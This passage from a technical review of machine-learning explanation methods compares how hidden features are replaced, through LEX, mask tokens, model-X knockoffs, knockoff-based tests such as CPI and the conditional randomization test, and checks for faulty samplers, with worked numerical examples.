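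Which method is faster depends on how many predictions need explaining. In one of Olsen and colleagues' simulations with eight features, VAEAC trained in under a minute but then took about nine seconds per explanation, mostly to run the explained model. Their masked network took seven and a half hours to train and tune, then produced 250 explanations in two seconds. At these speeds, the masked network is faster overall after about 3,000 explanations, or about 330 without tuning. A faster explained model would favour VAEAC.

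### Random draws in a selector-based explainer

A selector-based explainer can also use a sampler. *Explainability as statistical inference* presents LEX, a probabilistic model that includes L2X, INVASE and REAL-X as special cases. A selector with parameters $\beta$ draws a selection $s$, a replacement rule fills in the other features, and a predictor with parameters $\theta$ returns the label's probability:

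$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p_\beta(s \mid x)\; E_{\tilde x_{\text{rest}}}\bigl[\, q_\theta(y \mid x_s, \tilde x_{\text{rest}})\,\bigr].$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability over the data, while either penalising selected features or fixing their number. The three older methods average the logarithms of the predictor's probabilities over selections, whereas LEX takes the logarithm of the average. If two equally likely selections give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the older objective is −0.51 and the LEX objective is ln 0.65 = −0.43. The older objective is never larger than the LEX objective, so maximising it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

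The rule for filling in hidden features can be treated as a replaceable part of such an explainer. One can test the removal method alone by using random draws instead of a constant and leaving everything else unchanged.

The first tests used S1 to S3, the synthetic datasets used to test REAL-X. Each selector chose a fixed number of features, between two and nine. On S3, where five features always matter, random draws gave better selections and higher accuracy than zero filling, with or without REAL-X's random masks, once the number was close to five. On S1, random draws did better once the number approached five, the larger of the two correct sizes. On S2, they were usually better above five, but the results varied more. Because the features are independent and normal, the correct conditional sampler is a standard normal draw. The tests therefore show an advantage of random draws over constants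 when the sampler does not have to be learned.

In the harder Switching Panels test, each image shows a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing side by side in random order, and the label is the digit. Any selected pixel on the clothing side is a mistake. The sampler was a mixture model, which picks one of several typical images based on the visible pixels and draws the hidden pixels from it. When the selectors could choose about 10% of the pixels, roughly the share needed for a digit, random draws led to fewer mistakes than zero filling with or without REAL-X's training. They also beat LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP.

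The advantage disappeared on photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, where the task was to recognise a smile and a correct selection lay in a box around the mouth. VAEAC, constant filling and marginal draws all performed about equally well, even though marginal draws put pieces of one face into another. Unrealistic replacements evidently didn't limit performance on this task. One possible reason is that the mouth is in nearly the same place in every cropped photograph, so a selector can do well by choosing the same region each time.

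### Which value should mark a hidden feature

The LEX paper also disputes REAL-X's advice on the mask token. A masked predictor that receives a constant for each hidden feature has to learn a function with sudden jumps. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9, the label is their sum, and zero marks a hidden feature, then the input (2, 0) means that $x_2$ is hidden, and the best prediction is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. For the input (2, 0.01), $x_2$ is visible and the best prediction is 2.01. Networks learn smooth functions more easily than such jumps, and each feature that can be hidden adds another jump.

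Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the data's range, which should make this easier because no real value is close to it. The LEX researchers tested constants from −10 to 9 on S3. Selections and accuracy became much worse for constants outside −1 to 1, even when the predictor had trained on random masks, as in REAL-X. They conclude that the advice is wrong and point out that Jethani and colleagues used zero in their own experiments.

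The result is a serious warning against following the advice literally, but it doesn't show that ambiguity is harmless. About a third of the real values in S3 lie outside −1 to 1, so performance fell well before the constants left the data's range. The size of the constant is a more likely cause. If the visible features have a standard deviation of 1 and each hidden one enters the network as 10, the hidden features dominate its calculations. Zero is still ambiguous for a yes-or-no feature such as diabetes, because no amount of training can separate "not diabetic" from "hidden" if both are coded as 0.

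Indicators like those in the cardiogenic shock study solve both problems, because the numbers stay small and the network doesn't have to learn a jump. Olsen and colleagues combined them with zeros for the hidden features. This design, shown in the "zeros and indicators" row above, beat the network with an out-of-range constant of −5 on all five datasets. Other changes contributed to that result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the indicators, but indicators add little overhead and there is no obvious reason to omit them.

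### Training the explained model to accept masks

People who control how the explained model is trained have a third option: they can hide random features during training so that the model itself learns to predict from partial inputs. This requires neither a sampler nor a separate masked predictor, and each restricted prediction takes one run of the model.

In 2021, Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed training text classifiers on masked texts alongside complete ones. They argued that if a classifier has never been trained on masked text, its output on such text depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, and so does the explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar developed the idea for masked language models in 2024. The original training of these models includes the mask token, but ordinary fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment classification uses only complete texts. Madsen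 and colleagues kept half of each fine-tuning batch complete and masked a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all.

A model that accepts missing values must also be trained on the kinds of gaps that the explanation will create. TabPFN, for example, accepts inputs with missing columns but performs poorly on them. For Shapley values, the training data should therefore include inputs with nearly every feature hidden.

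This option changes the model, so an auditor can't use it to explain a model already in service. It can also reduce accuracy on complete inputs, because the same network has to learn many more tasks. Another problem is that the model learns its predictions for partial inputs from the labels. For the earlier group of patients, whose risk is 0.7 but is predicted as 0.9, it could return 0.9 for complete records and 0.7 for partial ones. The score of the hidden features would then include the model's error of 0.2.

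## Sampling replacement values with model-X knockoffs

A conditional sampler has to draw new values whenever the set of visible features changes. With model-X knockoffs, one draw produces a synthetic copy of every feature. Any subset of the copies can then replace the matching originals, and the resulting sample still follows the data distribution. Knockoffs, which REAL-X does not use, come from statistics, where they serve as controls for deciding which features a label depends on. A knockoff that works well as a control may not work well as a replacement for a removed feature.

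### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A geneticist may have measured 1,000 genes per patient and want to know which of them a disease depends on. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature null if it carries no information about the label beyond what all the other features carry. They want to select as many non-null features as possible while limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null features among those selected:

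$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{|\hat S \cap \mathcal H_0|}{|\hat S|}\right].$$

Here $\hat S$ is the set of selected features, $\mathcal H_0$ is the set of null features, and the ratio counts as zero when nothing is selected.

Their method gives each feature $X_j$ a knockoff $\tilde X_j$. The knockoffs must have two properties. Swapping any set $S$ of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged:

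$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X).$$

The knockoffs must also be independent of the label given the real features, $\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$. Generating them without using the label guarantees this.

The next step is to fit a model to the originals and knockoffs together. With a lasso, for example, the score $W_j$ can be the size of feature $j$'s coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. Other scores work too, provided that swapping a feature with its knockoff flips the sign of its own score and leaves all the other scores alone. For a null feature, nothing distinguishes the original from the knockoff, so a positive score is exactly as likely as a negative one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many strongly positive scores are false. To keep the FDR at or below $q$, one selects every feature with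 a score of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Suppose that $q$ is 0.2, twelve features score at least $t$, and one scores $-t$ or less. The ratio is 2/12, or 0.17, so all twelve pass. With $q$ = 0.1, at least ten features must pass for the ratio to be small enough, even with no negative scores. The rule would therefore usually select nothing for a hospital model with 42 features, six of which matter. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, list the need for many features as a weakness of this rule.

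The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between features and label, but *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) notes that it relies entirely on exact knowledge of the features' distribution and on valid knockoffs. Candès and colleagues argue that assuming this knowledge is reasonable in genetics, where researchers understand how genetic variants occur together much better than they understand diseases, and in fields with plenty of unlabelled data. On data about Crohn's disease, their method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

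### Making the copies

If the features are independent, a fresh draw from the same distribution is a valid knockoff. For dependent features, Candès and colleagues give a sequential construction. It draws $\tilde X_1$ from the distribution of $X_1$ given all the other features, then $\tilde X_2$ from the distribution of $X_2$ given all the other features and $\tilde X_1$, and so on, each time conditioning on the knockoffs drawn so far. The features can be taken in any order. The construction is hard to carry out because every step needs a new conditional distribution that includes the earlier knockoffs.

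For normally distributed features there is a formula. Assume that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and write $\Sigma$ for their correlation matrix. Each knockoff keeps its original's correlations with all the other features but has a correlation of only $1 - s_j$ with the original itself. Given the observed values $x$, the knockoffs are then normal with

$$\text{mean } x - \text{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}x, \qquad \text{covariance } 2\,\text{diag}(s) - \text{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\text{diag}(s).$$

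The user chooses the numbers $s_j$. Larger values make the knockoffs less like the original features, which makes real effects easier to detect, but if the values are too large, the joint covariance matrix of the features and knockoffs is no longer positive semidefinite and therefore not valid. The simplest choice is to use the same value for every feature, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

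When the distribution is neither normal nor known, one can train a neural network to turn the features and random noise into approximate knockoffs, using a loss that measures how far the knockoffs are from satisfying the swap property. *DiffKnock* (2025) uses a diffusion model.

### Knockoffs of the correlated pair

Take the two standard normal features with correlation 0.9 again. Their correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so the largest common value of $s$ is 0.2. The formula gives $\tilde x_2$ a mean of

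$$x_2 - \frac{0.2}{0.19}(x_2 - 0.9x_1) = 0.947x_1 - 0.053x_2$$

and a variance of 0.4 − 0.04/0.19, or about 0.19. Its correlation with $x_2$ is 0.8.

Conditional sampling gives a mean of $0.9x_1$ and a variance of 0.19. At (2, 2), its mean is 1.80 and the knockoff mean is 1.79, so replacing $x_2$ with knockoffs in the toy model with the odd rule gives an average output of 3.8, the same as with conditional sampling. The same draw $(\tilde x_1, \tilde x_2)$ also provides the replacements for removing $x_1$ or both features. Over the whole dataset, the inputs $(x_1, \tilde x_2)$, $(\tilde x_1, x_2)$ and $(\tilde x_1, \tilde x_2)$ all follow the distribution of the real data, so they trigger the odd rule no more often than real data do.

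The average output with knockoffs and the restricted prediction no longer agree when both features are removed. At (2, 2), both knockoffs have a mean of 1.79, and the average output is 3.6. The restricted prediction is the model's average over all the data, which is about zero.

| Visible features | Conditional sampling | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6 |
| $x_1$ only | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| $x_2$ only | 3.8 | 3.8 |
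| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 2 | 0.2 |

This happens because the swap property requires $\tilde x_2$ to have a correlation of 0.9 with the original $x_1$, even when $x_1$ has also been removed. Each knockoff therefore restores most of the information lost by removing the other feature. Drawing more knockoffs doesn't help, because every draw has the same dependence. A standard Shapley program that uses knockoffs will give groups of correlated features scores that are far too small, and nothing in the output will look wrong.

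### A knockoff can depend on the value it replaces

Even when only one feature is removed, its knockoff may carry information about it. In the pair, the mean of $x_2$'s knockoff gives $x_2$ itself a weight of $1 - s/0.19$. This weight is zero only when $s = 0.19$, and the knockoff of a single feature is then exactly a conditional draw. With $s = 0.1$, which is equally valid, the mean is $0.474(x_1 + x_2)$. For the input (2, 1.4), that is 1.61 instead of the conditional mean of 1.8, because the low value of $x_2$ lowers the mean of its own replacement.

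In the extreme case $s = 0$, the knockoff is an exact copy of the original feature. It satisfies both defining properties, since swapping two identical columns changes nothing, but replacing a feature with its copy removes no information. A sampler can therefore pass every test of the swap property and still give every feature a score of zero.

The sequential construction has the same weakness, and the order matters. If $x_1$ goes first, its knockoff is an ordinary conditional draw that doesn't depend on $x_1$. The draw for $x_2$ is then also conditioned on $\tilde x_1$, which was based on $x_2$. Given $x_1$ and $x_2$, the knockoff of $x_2$ has mean $0.50x_1 + 0.45x_2$, and its correlation with $x_2$ is 0.895. In the opposite order, the knockoff of $x_1$ resembles its original instead. Two symmetric features can therefore get different scores just because of the order.

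One pair of near-duplicates can also make the knockoffs of every other feature worse. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and a third is independent of both. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 0.01, so the common value of $s$ is 0.02, and the third feature's knockoff has a correlation of 0.98 with the original, even though an independent draw would be valid. Candès and colleagues warn that in high dimensions, using a common value makes features nearly indistinguishable from their knockoffs. They recommend choosing each $s_j$ separately by solving an optimisation problem, which would set the third feature's value to 1 in this example. For large problems, they approximate $\Sigma$ by separate blocks to keep the computation manageable.

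These difficulties matter less for scores averaged over a dataset. When $x_1 = 2$, $x_2$ averages 1.8, and over all such rows its knockoff has the correct mean of 1.8 and variance of 0.19. The shift affects individual rows, so knockoffs are better suited to determining whether a feature matters in general than to explaining one prediction. One draw is also too noisy to explain a single prediction, since its standard deviation in the example is 0.44, more than twice the score of 0.2 being estimated.

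### A direct test on handwritten digits

In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) used knockoffs to explain individual predictions. They were concerned that a good in-painter restores too much of what it is meant to remove, so pixels the classifier relies on are assigned no importance. Knockoffs should stay within the data distribution but differ from the original as much as possible.

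They trained a classifier on MNIST and explained 2,966 images that it had classified correctly. For each image, they ran FIDO's two searches, one for the smallest region that is enough to keep the classification and one for the smallest region whose replacement prevents it. They ran both searches with three kinds of replacement. The first "flipped" pixels to the background value. The second used a variational autoencoder trained to in-paint missing squares of 7 × 7 pixels. The third took pixels from a knockoff image, which was generated by a variational autoencoder that compresses each digit to five numbers. A version that used sixteen numbers overfitted.

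To make a knockoff image, they blanked one pixel, ran the image through the autoencoder, replaced the pixel with its decoded value, and then did the same for the next pixel in the changed image. As described, this differs from the sequential construction, because each new pixel overwrites an original that later steps should still condition on. For the correlated pair, this procedure would give $x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ a correlation of 0.73 instead of 0.9, even with exact distributions. The images may therefore not be valid knockoffs, even if the autoencoder makes no errors.

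The main measure was a saliency score, computed by drawing a box around the highlighted pixels, enlarging its contents to full size and classifying the result. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image, counted as at least 5%, minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class. Lower scores are better. A box that covers half the image and gives a probability of 0.99 scores −0.68. The box depends on how strongly a pixel must be highlighted to count, so Popescu and colleagues tried several thresholds.

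| Region and threshold | Flipped pixels | In-painting | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the class, 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | −0.418 |
| Keeps the class, 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
| Keeps the class, 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |
| Prevents the class, 0.5 | −0.349 | −0.374 | −0.398 |
| Prevents the class, 0.6 | −0.150 | −0.354 | −0.383 |

Knockoffs did best in four of these five rows, and their scores changed least with the threshold. But their overall lead comes mostly from the digits 0, 3 and 8, on which in-painting did badly. For the region that keeps the class, at a threshold of 0.5, the average score on those three digits was −0.14 with knockoffs and +0.49 with in-painting. In-painting did better on each of the digits 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, with an average of −0.57 against −0.39 for knockoffs.

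Popescu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The knockoff of a 0, 3 or 8 tends to be another of these three digits. The strokes that differ lie inside the original digit, so the box around them is small. Knockoffs of other digits often have strokes outside the original, which enlarges the box. The score therefore partly depends on the knockoff's shape. It does not account for which pixels the classifier relied on, so a better score means a more compact explanation, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

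The researchers also trained classifiers on only two digits at a time. With 3s and 8s, FIDO with knockoffs often highlighted the whole arcs that one would add or erase to turn one digit into the other, while in-painting highlighted a few pixels at the ends and curves. With 5s and 6s, the knockoff maps were noisier and had marks that were hard to interpret. The maps failed most clearly when the knockoff was a prototype, a typical example of the same digit, because that replacement doesn't reveal what separates the two classes.

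Highlighting the arcs that distinguish a 3 from an 8 helps someone who wants to know what would change the answer. It doesn't give a better estimate of the restricted prediction, which should restore predictable pixels. Popescu and colleagues also reused one knockoff image throughout the search for each explanation, so the result depends on which digit that image resembles. Averaging over several knockoffs would show how much the choice of image matters. They didn't test natural images, where making good knockoffs is much harder, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

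A more recent test also gives little reason to prefer knockoffs as replacements. Ellinson and colleagues replaced the marginal draws in Hide&Seek with neural-network knockoffs. On five of their six kinds of synthetic data with independent features, the share of relevant features found changed by no more than one percentage point. On the sixth, it fell from 98% to 89%. Knockoffs could hardly have improved on marginal draws there, since marginal draws are correct when features are independent. But marginal draws also did better when features were correlated.

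Ellinson and colleagues point out that the swap property covers only sets chosen independently of the data, whereas a selector chooses the set after receiving the input. Suppose a selector hides $x_2$ in the correlated pair exactly when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$. Half the knockoffs that replace these values are smaller than $x_1$, so $x_2$ is the smaller feature in 75% of the resulting inputs instead of 50%, even with perfect knockoffs. FIDO also adapts its masks to the image, so Popescu and colleagues' test has the same problem. Using conditional draws instead of knockoffs doesn't solve it.

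### Testing importance across a dataset

Knockoffs have a firmer place in tests of whether a feature helps a model predict in general. Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact (CPI) works with any model that has a loss function. One trains the model once, replaces the feature of interest with its knockoff in the test data, and records the change in loss for each row:

$$\Delta_i = L(f, \tilde z_i) - L(f, z_i).$$

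Here $z_i$ is test row $i$ with its label and $\tilde z_i$ is the same row with the knockoff value. The CPI is the average of $\Delta_i$, and a one-sided t-test checks whether it is greater than zero. If the loss rises by 0.02 on average over 400 test rows, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.01, the t-statistic is 2 and the p-value is about 0.02. For small samples, Watson and Wright use an exact test that swaps the two losses within rows, in every possible combination of rows. One can also replace several features together to test them as a group.

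The simulations used ten correlated features and 10,000 datasets of 1,000 rows, with linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The CPI test flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time, as intended. With numerical outcomes, it also reached full power, except when a linear model was fitted to nonlinear data. A feature that the model fails to use can't affect its loss, so a non-significant CPI may reflect a bad model.

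In tests with 300 rows and 1,000 features, 60 of them relevant, the CPI found more of the relevant features than the original selection rule when the features were independent. The original rule found more when correlations between neighbouring features exceeded 0.5. Making the knockoffs can be the slowest step. It took about 49 hours for 13,064 genes measured in 94 breast cancer samples.

The size of a CPI score depends on how the knockoffs were made, so it needs more careful interpretation than its p-value. Suppose the label is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the model has learned this exactly. Replacing $x_2$ with its knockoff then raises the expected squared error by $2s$, which is 0.4 for $s$ = 0.2 and 0.2 for $s$ = 0.1, with the same model and data. If $s$ differs between features, a ranking by CPI partly reflects those differences. Reporting each feature's correlation with its knockoff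 next to its score would let readers see this.

Most tables also contain categorical features, which Gaussian knockoffs handle badly. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) combines the CPI with a sampler that Kormaksson and colleagues proposed in 2021. The sampler follows the sequential construction. It predicts each numerical feature with a penalised linear regression and each categorical feature with a penalised logistic regression, then draws the knockoff from the predicted distribution. Each category has to occur often enough to estimate its probability.

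In a simulation with ten-level categories, this version detected a relevant categorical feature about 90% of the time with 2,000 rows. Normal knockoffs detected it about 50% of the time with 7,000 rows, and neural-network knockoffs about 70%. All three kept false alarms near 5%, so the main harm from an unsuitable sampler in this test was missing real effects. All three had high power when the categories were binary.

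In their example with real data, Blesch and colleagues predict the prices of 4,463 nearly round diamonds. Simple shuffling ranked length, width, depth and weight highly. The CPI ranked weight, colour and clarity highly and gave the three dimensions little importance. They explain that weight is roughly length × width × depth × 0.0061, so the dimensions add nothing once weight is known. But weight can also be calculated from the dimensions, so by the definition of a null feature, it should add almost nothing either. It probably scored highly because a linear regression can't reproduce a product of three features, so the knockoff of weight differed from the real weight more than it should have. When one feature is nearly a function of others, a conditional test can't establish which of them is important.

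The t-test's assumptions can also fail when a model has learned to ignore an irrelevant feature. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) note in *Semi-knockoffs* that replacing such a feature barely changes the loss in any row. The average change and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow the distribution that the t-test assumes. Watson and Wright's simulations show that the false alarm rate can still be close to 5%, but they don't prove that it always is. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks, avoids the problem of vanishing variance.

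Reyero Lobo and colleagues' own method compares two replacements with each other instead of comparing a replacement with the original. One uses a prediction of the feature from the other features, and the second uses a prediction from those features and the label. For an irrelevant feature, the label adds nothing to the prediction, so neither replacement should give systematically better results. Comparing the two replacements removes the need to hold back test data, which would reduce power in small studies. The guarantees are exact if the two average predictions are known, but in practice they must be estimated.

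### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues also propose a test that produces a p-value for each feature without knockoffs. The conditional randomization test first computes any importance statistic $T$ on the real data, such as the size of a lasso coefficient. It then replaces the feature's whole column with conditional draws given the other features, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $K$ times. The p-value is

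$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{K + 1}.$$

If 3 of 99 artificial columns give a statistic at least as large as the real column's, the p-value is 4/100. For a null feature, the real column is another draw from the same distribution, so the p-value is valid for any sample size and any statistic. The test needs only the distribution of one feature given all the others, which an ordinary conditional sampler can supply. Knockoffs are harder to make because they must satisfy the swap property for all features jointly.

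The drawback of the randomization test is that it requires refitting the model many times. Suppose a study has 1,000 features, expects 50 discoveries and wants an FDR of 10%. The usual correction for multiple tests then requires p-values below 0.1 × 50/1,000, or 0.005, which takes at least 200 draws per feature. Testing every feature therefore takes at least 200,000 model fits, compared with one for the knockoff procedure. Candès and colleagues found the randomization test more powerful but too computationally demanding for large problems.

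Two later versions reduce this computation. The holdout randomization test, from Tansey and colleagues, trains one model, then recomputes only its loss on separate test data for each new column. The distilled version, from Liu and colleagues, fits one model per feature to predict the label from the other features, then tests whether the feature explains what that model doesn't. The holdout version takes little extra work for someone who already has a trained model and a conditional sampler.

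### Tests for a single prediction

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, bring error control to the explanation of individual predictions. They first point out that the usual null hypothesis doesn't fit, because a neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs and changing any input will normally change the output at least slightly. Every feature then counts as relevant, so no selection can be false and the FDR is zero even if the explanation is poor.

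They ask instead whether the output is surprisingly large compared with the outputs for plausible values of the feature. Their interpretability randomization test draws $K$ replacements, runs the model on each and calculates a p-value with the formula above. Take the model $x_1 + x_2$ without the odd rule. At (2, 2), about 32% of conditional draws of $x_2$ give an output of 4 or more, so $x_2$ isn't important. At (2, 2.9), only 0.6% of draws reach the model's output of 4.9, so $x_2$ is important. An important feature in this sense must have an unusual value that affects the output, so a feature with an entirely typical value can't be important, even if the model relies on it heavily.

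Thousands of draws per feature are impractical for large image and text models, so Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test. It draws one replacement per feature, subtracts the new output from the original, and applies the knockoff threshold to all the differences, which serve as the $W_j$ scores. The replacements are ordinary conditional draws, which are valid knockoffs only if the features are independent.

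The proof of FDR control requires the differences to be independent. Burns and colleagues prove a weaker bound for testing several features in each of many independent inputs. It equals the target rate multiplied by the largest number of features tested in any one input. They call this bound slightly looser, but it quickly becomes useless as that number grows. In their image experiment, they tested 222 hand-picked patches in 50 images at a target of 0.2. At least one image must have had five or more patches, so the bound was at least 1, and an FDR can never exceed 1.

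In simulations with a known answer, the FDR was much lower than this bound. At a target of 0.2, it was below the target in almost every setting and reached 0.212 in the worst one. Power ranged from above 90% for a neural network with independent features to almost zero for a model with sudden jumps and correlated features.

On the photographs, the one-shot test selected 72 of the 222 patches. Burns and colleagues traced many of the odd selections to bad replacements. In a picture of an airship, replacing the airship reduced its predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.05, as expected. But the test also selected an empty patch of sky, because the in-painter had filled it with something unrealistic and the probability fell to 0.81. Looking at the replaced images is an easy way to catch such problems, and statistical control can't substitute for it. Shifting the automatically chosen patches by one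 pixel also changed some selections. On average, about 75% of the patches selected in at least one of two such runs were selected in both.

### What the guarantee covers

The FDR guarantee of knockoffs doesn't apply to a saliency map made with them. It applies to a set of features selected with the knockoff threshold, where a false discovery is a selected feature that is independent of the label across the population, given the other features. A saliency map ranks the pixels of one image by their effect on one model's output and has no corresponding null hypothesis. The proof of the guarantee also relies on the balance of positive and negative scores, which a cutoff such as 0.5 on a FIDO map doesn't use.

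Dataset-wide scores from an already trained model can also fail. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the CPI is not a valid $W_j$ in the selection rule, because swapping some other feature with its knockoff changes the model's predictions and therefore the score of feature $j$, which should stay the same. Testing each feature's CPI separately and correcting the p-values is a legitimate alternative, but it relies on the assumptions of those tests. Using the knockoff threshold with a neural network requires training the network on originals and knockoffs together and treating both alike. *DiffKnock* does this, and compares how sensitive the loss is to each feature and to its knockoff. The result describes the relationship between features and label that this new network learned, so it doesn't explain a model already in use.

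The FDR is the share of false discoveries averaged over repetitions of the whole study. In any one study, the share can be well above the target level, and with estimated knockoffs even the average is only approximately controlled. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, to select the features related to a labelled task. It overstates the guarantee by suggesting that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

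## Testing the learned feature model and recognising its failures

Conditional samplers and estimated knockoffs are fitted models, and their errors affect the scores. A score of −1.8 can mean that a feature lowered the prediction or that the sampler drew bad replacements for it. The explanation doesn't show which, so the sampler needs separate tests. The right tests depend on the errors one expects.

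### Wrong dependence between features

Suppose someone estimates the correlation between the two features as 0.5 instead of 0.9, perhaps by shrinking the covariance matrix too strongly on a small dataset. With $x_1 = 2$ visible, the sampler should draw $x_2$ from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, but it draws from one with mean 1 and variance 0.75. The sum of the features then averages 3 instead of 3.8. The odd rule, which adds 10 when the features differ by more than 1.5, applies to 28% of the draws instead of 0.15%, and so adds 2.8 on average. This brings the average output to 5.8 and changes the score of $x_2$ from +0.2 to −1.8.

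This result combines two errors with opposite signs. Without the odd rule, the score would be +1, five times the correct value, because the sampler underestimates how well $x_1$ predicts $x_2$. This error also occurs in smooth models. The other error comes from off-distribution inputs, and its size and sign depend on how the model behaves there.

Comparing the two features within each row reveals the problem. They differ by more than 1.5 in 13% of the completed rows but only 0.08% of the real ones. Histograms of each feature miss this because, over the whole dataset, the draws of $x_2$ still have mean 0 and variance 1, exactly like the real values. In real tables, a simple first check is to count impossible combinations, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one.

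### Draws that vary too little

Some generators return nearly the same completion every time. Suppose the visible features leave two diagnoses equally likely, and the model predicts a risk of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The correct restricted prediction is 0.5, but a sampler that always draws the first diagnosis gives 0.9. For a patient who has that diagnosis, the diagnosis then gets an importance score of 0 instead of 0.4. Because the draws are identical, their standard error is zero, and repeating the explanation gives the same wrong answer.

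A milder failure leaves the average intact but distorts the tails. Halving the standard deviation of the $x_2$ draws in the pair, from 0.44 to 0.22, leaves the average of $x_1 + x_2$ at 3.8. But a test such as Burns and colleagues', which measures how often a replacement gives an output at least as high as the real value does, then greatly overstates significance. At (2, 2.4), its p-value falls from 0.08 to 0.003.

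A rank check detects this. For each held-out row, the check hides a known value, draws 99 replacements from the model and ranks the real value among them. If the model is correct, the real value should be among the five lowest or five highest values in 10% of the rows. With the halved standard deviation, this happens in about 41% of them.

### Rare groups and rare sets of visible features

Suppose a third feature marks a group containing 1% of the patients, in which the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −0.9 instead of 0.9, and the sampler has not learned the difference. For a patient in this group with $x_1 = 2$, it draws $x_2$ around 1.8 when it should draw around −1.8. The restricted prediction of $x_1 + x_2$ is then 3.8 instead of 0.2. The squared error of the sampler's average draw is 3.43 in this group and 0.19 elsewhere, but the average over all patients is only 0.22. Nobody would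 notice this failure without computing the error for each group separately. If a group has only a few dozen rows, its error estimate is rough, and the explanation should come with a warning.

Like masked predictors, neural samplers can perform poorly on sets of visible features that were rare in training. With 20 features, each hidden with probability 0.5, only 0.02% of the training masks leave two or fewer visible. But a Shapley value gives the same total weight to each set size from 0 to 19, so sets of at most two features get 15% of the weight. No sampler is needed for the empty set, since the restricted prediction is the model's average over real rows.

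### In-painting that restores the object

As explained earlier, an in-painter can be right to replace a dog's nose with another nose. It makes an error when it restores an object more often than that object appears in real images with the same surroundings. Suppose 30% of photographs with a certain street background contain a car, and a classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.95 when one is present and 0.05 otherwise. Hiding the car should then give an average probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. If the in-painter paints a car 90% of the time, the average is 0.86. The region's score, which is the drop from 0.95, is then 0.09 instead of 0.63, so the most important region in the picture looks almost irrelevant.

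Looking at a few dozen completions shows how often the object returns, but not how often it should, because few real photographs closely match the visible part. One common reason it returns is that the mask fits the object so tightly that its shadow stays visible. A car's shadow does reveal the car, so the low score is correct, but most people who hide a car want to hide its shadow too. Enlarging the mask to cover the shadow solves this.

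### Generator bias credited to the explained model

A generator that exaggerates a stereotype can make the explained model appear to rely on it. Suppose a model returns 1 for men and 0 for women and ignores occupation. In the data, half of all people and 60% of engineers are men, but the generator makes 90% of engineers men. For a male engineer, the Shapley value of occupation should be ½(0.6 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.05. With the generator it is ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.20, four times the correct value.

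Here, counting the men among engineers exposes the bias. When many features are visible, too few rows match for counting to work, but one can run the same sampler on a trivial model that returns the value of a single feature. The restricted prediction of this model is the feature's conditional average, which an ordinary regression can also estimate. If the sampler and a good regression disagree, the sampler is probably at fault, since the trivial model adds no error of its own.

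### How far a wrong sampler can move the scores

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove bounds on how much scores can change when the input or the model changes. One of them compares the restricted predictions for two sets of visible values, $x_S$ and $x_S'$:

$$|f_S(x_S) - f_S(x_S')| \le L\,\|x_S - x_S'\|_2 + 2B\, d_{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S),\, p(\cdot \mid x_S')\bigr).$$

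$L$ limits how steeply the model's output can change, and $B$ is the largest absolute output. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is half the total absolute difference between two densities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Lin and colleagues assume that conditional sampling is exact, so this bound says nothing directly about a faulty sampler. The same argument does cover one, however. Keep the input fixed and let $q$ be the sampler's distribution for the removed features. The first term disappears, leaving

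$$|f_S - \hat f_S| = \left|\int f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\,(p - q)\,dx_{\text{rest}}\right| \le 2B\, d_{TV}(p, q).$$

They also show that for Shapley values and for removing one feature at a time, the error of the whole list of $d$ scores is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest error in any restricted prediction. Combining the two steps gives

$$\|\phi - \hat\phi\|_2 \le 4B\sqrt{d}\; \max_S d_{TV}(p, q).$$

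If a model returns probabilities, subtracting ½ from every output leaves the scores unchanged and makes $B$ equal to ½. The error in each restricted prediction is then at most the total variation distance, and the error in each score is at most twice the largest of these distances.

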